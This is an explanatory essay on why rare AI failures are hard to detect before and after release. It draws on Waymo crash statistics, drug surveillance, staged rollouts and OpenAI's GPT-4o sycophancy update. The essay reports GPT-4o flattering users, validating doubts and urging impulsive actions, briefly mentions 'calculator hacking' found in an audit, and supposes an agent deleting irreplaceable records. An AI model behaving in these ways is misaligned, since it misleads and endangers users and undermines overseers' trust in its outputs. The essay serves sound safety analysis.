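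Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous dose for one rarely prescribed drug and answers correctly about every other drug. If no test prompt mentions that drug, importance sampling and ALE cannot measure the failure, and the answers about other drugs include no near-failures for fitting Jones and colleagues' line. A pharmacist who thinks to ask about the drug will find the error with one question.

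## Finding rare errors after release

A user will eventually ask about the rarely prescribed drug, even if no tester thinks to. Release could therefore provide the large sample of typical use that testing lacks. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day and fails in 0.3 percent of them produces 3,000 failures daily. If the developer grades a random 10,000 of those conversations, about 30 will contain a failure, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.43 percent for the failure rate.

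After release, the developer has plenty of conversations but must still find the failures in them. Grading 10,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 333 hours. At a million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations happens ten times a day, but a daily sample of 10,000 will include one only about one day in ten. After 30 days of sampling, the developer has a 95 percent chance of having seen at least one such failure, and users have had about 300.

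Some failures are hard to recognise even when a grader reads them. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false flags to catch a useful share of conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and that small differences in method can significantly change the reported rates. Clinicians who judged the model's responses in such conversations agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, so a fall in a published rate could come from a new definition.

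The developer may not have the records either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that monitoring after release draws on data about where companies have built a model into their products, data about how people use those products, and incident reports. A company that sells its model to other businesses may have to rely on them for the usage data.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In 77.1 percent of them, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. Companies may still have been monitoring in those cases, since they rarely publish such records and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. The study reports a compliance rate of 87.5 percent where a company's own monitoring detected the incident and 5.3 percent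 where outsiders did, but this comparison is partly circular because detecting an incident internally is itself evidence of monitoring.

### Driverless cars

If real use can establish how safe an AI system is, it should do so for driverless cars, because a crash is much easier to recognise than a bad answer and US rules require companies to report their driverless cars' crashes.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

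That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, showing it with 80 percent power would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same improvement for injuries would take 161 million miles.

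Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
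| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

(The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.)

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the human benchmark predicts 58, so chance can't explain the gap. If the benchmark is right, the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 13 percent of the human rate. Waymo also has enough data to show significant reductions in several types of injury crash, including those with pedestrians (93 percent), with cyclists (86 percent) and at intersections (96 percent). The reduction in rear-end crashes is smaller (48 percent) but still significant. Among crashes that set off an airbag, the data don't establish a reduction for two types. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier collision), compared with 30 expected.

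Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate fatality rate. At the national rate in the RAND report, its mileage would have produced about three deaths, so even with no deaths it would fall just short of the RAND threshold of 275 million miles. With one death, the threshold rises to 435 million miles.

The RAND figure of 11 billion miles is too pessimistic if driverless cars prevent most deaths. If they reduce the death rate by 80 percent, about as much as Waymo has reduced injury crashes, there is an 87 percent chance that they would have two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles. That is few enough to show that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would reach 578 million miles in about a year and a half. A 20 percent improvement would take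 more than 50 years to show at the same pace.

### Problems with the human baseline

The result also depends on the human crash rate, which is hard to measure. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But Waymo reports 90 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix, because the human rate it uses for comparison is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

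Human drivers don't report all their crashes, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. That figure is a national estimate with no error bars, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit the cities where its cars operate. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and doesn't account for the time of day. The reduction would be smaller if Waymo's cars were compared with sober, attentive drivers in new cars.

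Comparisons of crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then crashes with someone outside its fleet has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. The RAND threshold is based on deaths per mile driven by everyone, so it is only a rough guide for a single fleet.

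The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact in those years, so after removing duplicates, the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 percent qualified, and 64 of those that did involved Waymo cars without a driver. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than the human rate overall and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

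That judgment about which crashes count is open to dispute, but the researchers would have had to miss about two thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for its advantage to disappear. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. IIHS largely agrees, saying the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of autonomous vehicles. It could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't disclose their mileage.

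Waymo's totals also pool every version of its software. The company says this is normal in safety research and that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power. It relies on a separate safety review to approve each new version. The 271.3 million miles show that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but a version installed last week may have driven only a few million of them.

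### What drug regulators learn after approval

Drug regulators have long accepted that trials will miss rare side effects. *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to receive such a drug before approval, with 300 to 600 of them taking it for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the guideline puts the one-year rate at no more than 3 percent, which is the rule of three.

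Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A trial with 1,500 people has a 78 percent chance of including at least one person with a 1-in-1,000 reaction, but the chance is only 14 percent for a 1-in-10,000 reaction. And one case may not be enough to show that the drug caused the reaction.

After approval, regulators rely heavily on reports from doctors and patients. This worked quickly for Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine against COVID-19, which US regulators authorised on February 27, 2021. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) recounts that health agencies recommended pausing its use on April 13, after six reports of an unusual combination of brain clots and low platelet counts. By April 21, doctors had confirmed 15 cases of the syndrome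 after 7.98 million doses. The clinical trial had included one case of the same kind of clot.

*Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* gives a later rate of 3.53 cases per million first doses. At that rate, a trial would have had to vaccinate about 850,000 people for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The surveillance system detected the syndrome in six weeks because it was distinctive, usually began about a week after vaccination, and put every confirmed patient in hospital.

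Even so, far more people were affected than the six already reported. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* counts 54 cases among people vaccinated by the end of August, 39 of whom had received the vaccine before the pause. Some of those 39 had not yet fallen ill when the agencies acted, and the agencies had not yet received reports of others.

Most side effects are less distinctive. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that found that as many as 94 percent of reactions went unreported. In Canada, doctors reported only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that is hard to overlook. The reporting rate also varies between drugs and over time. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports to the European database rose mainly because people outside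 the health professions reported more non-serious reactions after a change in the law. Regulators can spot a problem from a count of reports, but they can't work out how often it occurs unless they know what share of cases people report.

Finding rare errors after release can take years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. After approval, 32 percent had at least one new safety problem serious enough for official action. These problems led to three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety announcements. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the problems took a median of 4.2 years to emerge.

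A developer has some advantages over a drug company. It can replace a faulty model for everyone in a day, and it often has logs of the model's outputs. A random sample of those logs does not depend on anyone filing a report, so the developer can use it to estimate the error rate with a known margin of error.

But quick replacement also makes evidence go out of date. A drug is the same chemical 4.2 years after approval, whereas OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to one ChatGPT model in about a year. If a problem takes even six months to emerge, the version that had it could already have been replaced, and nobody would know whether the current version still has it.

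Users may also never notice a failure. A patient with a rash knows that something is wrong, even if neither they nor their doctor connects it with the drug. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong answer about tax law has no such warning, and if the tax office penalises them two years later, they may not remember where they got the idea.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the damage by giving a new version to a few users first. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes two common ways to start. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version, and the developer expands or reverses the release depending on the measurements. In a shadow release, the new version answers real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. A shadow release exposes no users to the new failures, but it can't show how they react to the new answers.

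The table shows what a developer could learn from a week at each stage if every user has one conversation a day and reports 1 percent of failures. These stage sizes are illustrative:

| Users | Failures in a week at a 0.3% rate | Rate with a 95% chance of at least one failure | Rate with a 95% chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.043% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 210 | 0.0043% | 0.43% |
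| 100,000 | 2,100 | 0.00043% | 0.043% |
| 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 0.00004% | 0.004% |

With 1,000 users and a failure rate of 0.3 percent, 21 conversations would go wrong in the first week, but users would usually report none of them. A developer who took the lack of reports to mean that nothing had failed would expand the release.

The number of failures that users experience before a repair has two parts:

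failures before repair = reports needed / share of failures reported + error rate × volume × response time

Suppose a developer acts after ten reports and needs three days to respond. If users report 1 percent of failures, it takes about 1,000 failures to produce ten reports. With a failure rate of 0.3 percent and a million conversations a day, that takes about eight hours, and another 9,000 failures occur during the three-day response. At 10,000 conversations a day, only 90 failures occur during the response, but the ten reports take more than a month to arrive. A smaller release stage therefore reduces the number of failures after the developer notices the problem, but not the number needed to notice it.

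Grading reduces the first part. If the developer grades all 10,000 conversations from the first day of the small stage, it will find about 30 failures that evening, and users will have had about 120 failures before the repair. That number rises to 1,090 if the developer waits for reports, and to 10,000 if it also releases to everyone at once. If the developer checks the results every day, it needs a sequential test to avoid false alarms.

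Early users also have to be typical. Enthusiasts who volunteer for a trial may use a chatbot mainly for programming, so failures in its relationship advice would appear only at a later stage. Short trials also miss problems that develop slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. Drug regulators address this by requiring trials in which some patients take a drug for a full year, but a developer that updates its model every ten weeks can't test each version for that long.

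### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's tests on prepared prompts, and an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

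The problem was clear after two days of monitoring. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Low statistical power probably doesn't explain why the A/B test missed the problem. OpenAI hasn't published the number of users in the test or the rate of sycophantic answers, so outsiders can't calculate the power. But people noticed the behaviour within days, so it can't have been very rare. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic answers from 5 to 10 percent, grading 435 answers from each version would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Even a small A/B test on ChatGPT should produce that many answers.

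Nobody graded those answers for sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model can do well on all of these measures. Testing a hundred times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update.

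OpenAI had added users' ratings as a new training signal, and thinks this may have contributed to the sycophancy. If so, the A/B test partly relied on the same signal that had distorted the model. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that combining them caused the harm.

A trial could still have been too small to detect the worst consequences. If one conversation in 100,000 encouraged someone to do something dangerous, a trial with 10,000 conversations would probably have included no such case. OpenAI needed a measure of sycophancy to detect the common behaviour. It would also have needed a far larger sample to detect the rare harm, or would have had to infer that harm from the common behaviour.

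OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good. It also proposed an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The new tests cover a failure OpenAI already knows about, so to find other kinds it needs people or programs that look for anything odd, as its testers did here and as it did later in the audit that found calculator hacking.

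### Errors that cannot wait for release

The GPT-4o update was close to the best case for learning about a failure after release. The failure was common and visible, and OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

A single failure by an AI agent can do permanent harm before anyone reads the log. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, fixing the agent the next day doesn't bring them back. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's commands, requests for passwords and outgoing messages pass through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable. When the checkpoint blocks a dangerous action, the developer can learn from the failure without the harm. But the checkpoint, like other graders, can make mistakes, and an action it wrongly allows takes effect immediately.

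Other failures stay hidden because they look like harms that happen anyway. If a chatbot wrongly reassures some people with chest pain, the resulting deaths will look like any other deaths from heart attacks. The ICH guideline calls for larger trials when a drug might add to an already significant rate of illness or death, and a developer could likewise keep some randomly chosen users on the old version for comparison. Suppose 1 percent of users suffer a certain harm anyway and the new version raises this to 1.05 percent. Detecting the rise with 80 percent power would take about 640,000 users in each group, and the developer would have to find out what happened to all of them. By then, the new version would have harmed about 320 extra people in its group.
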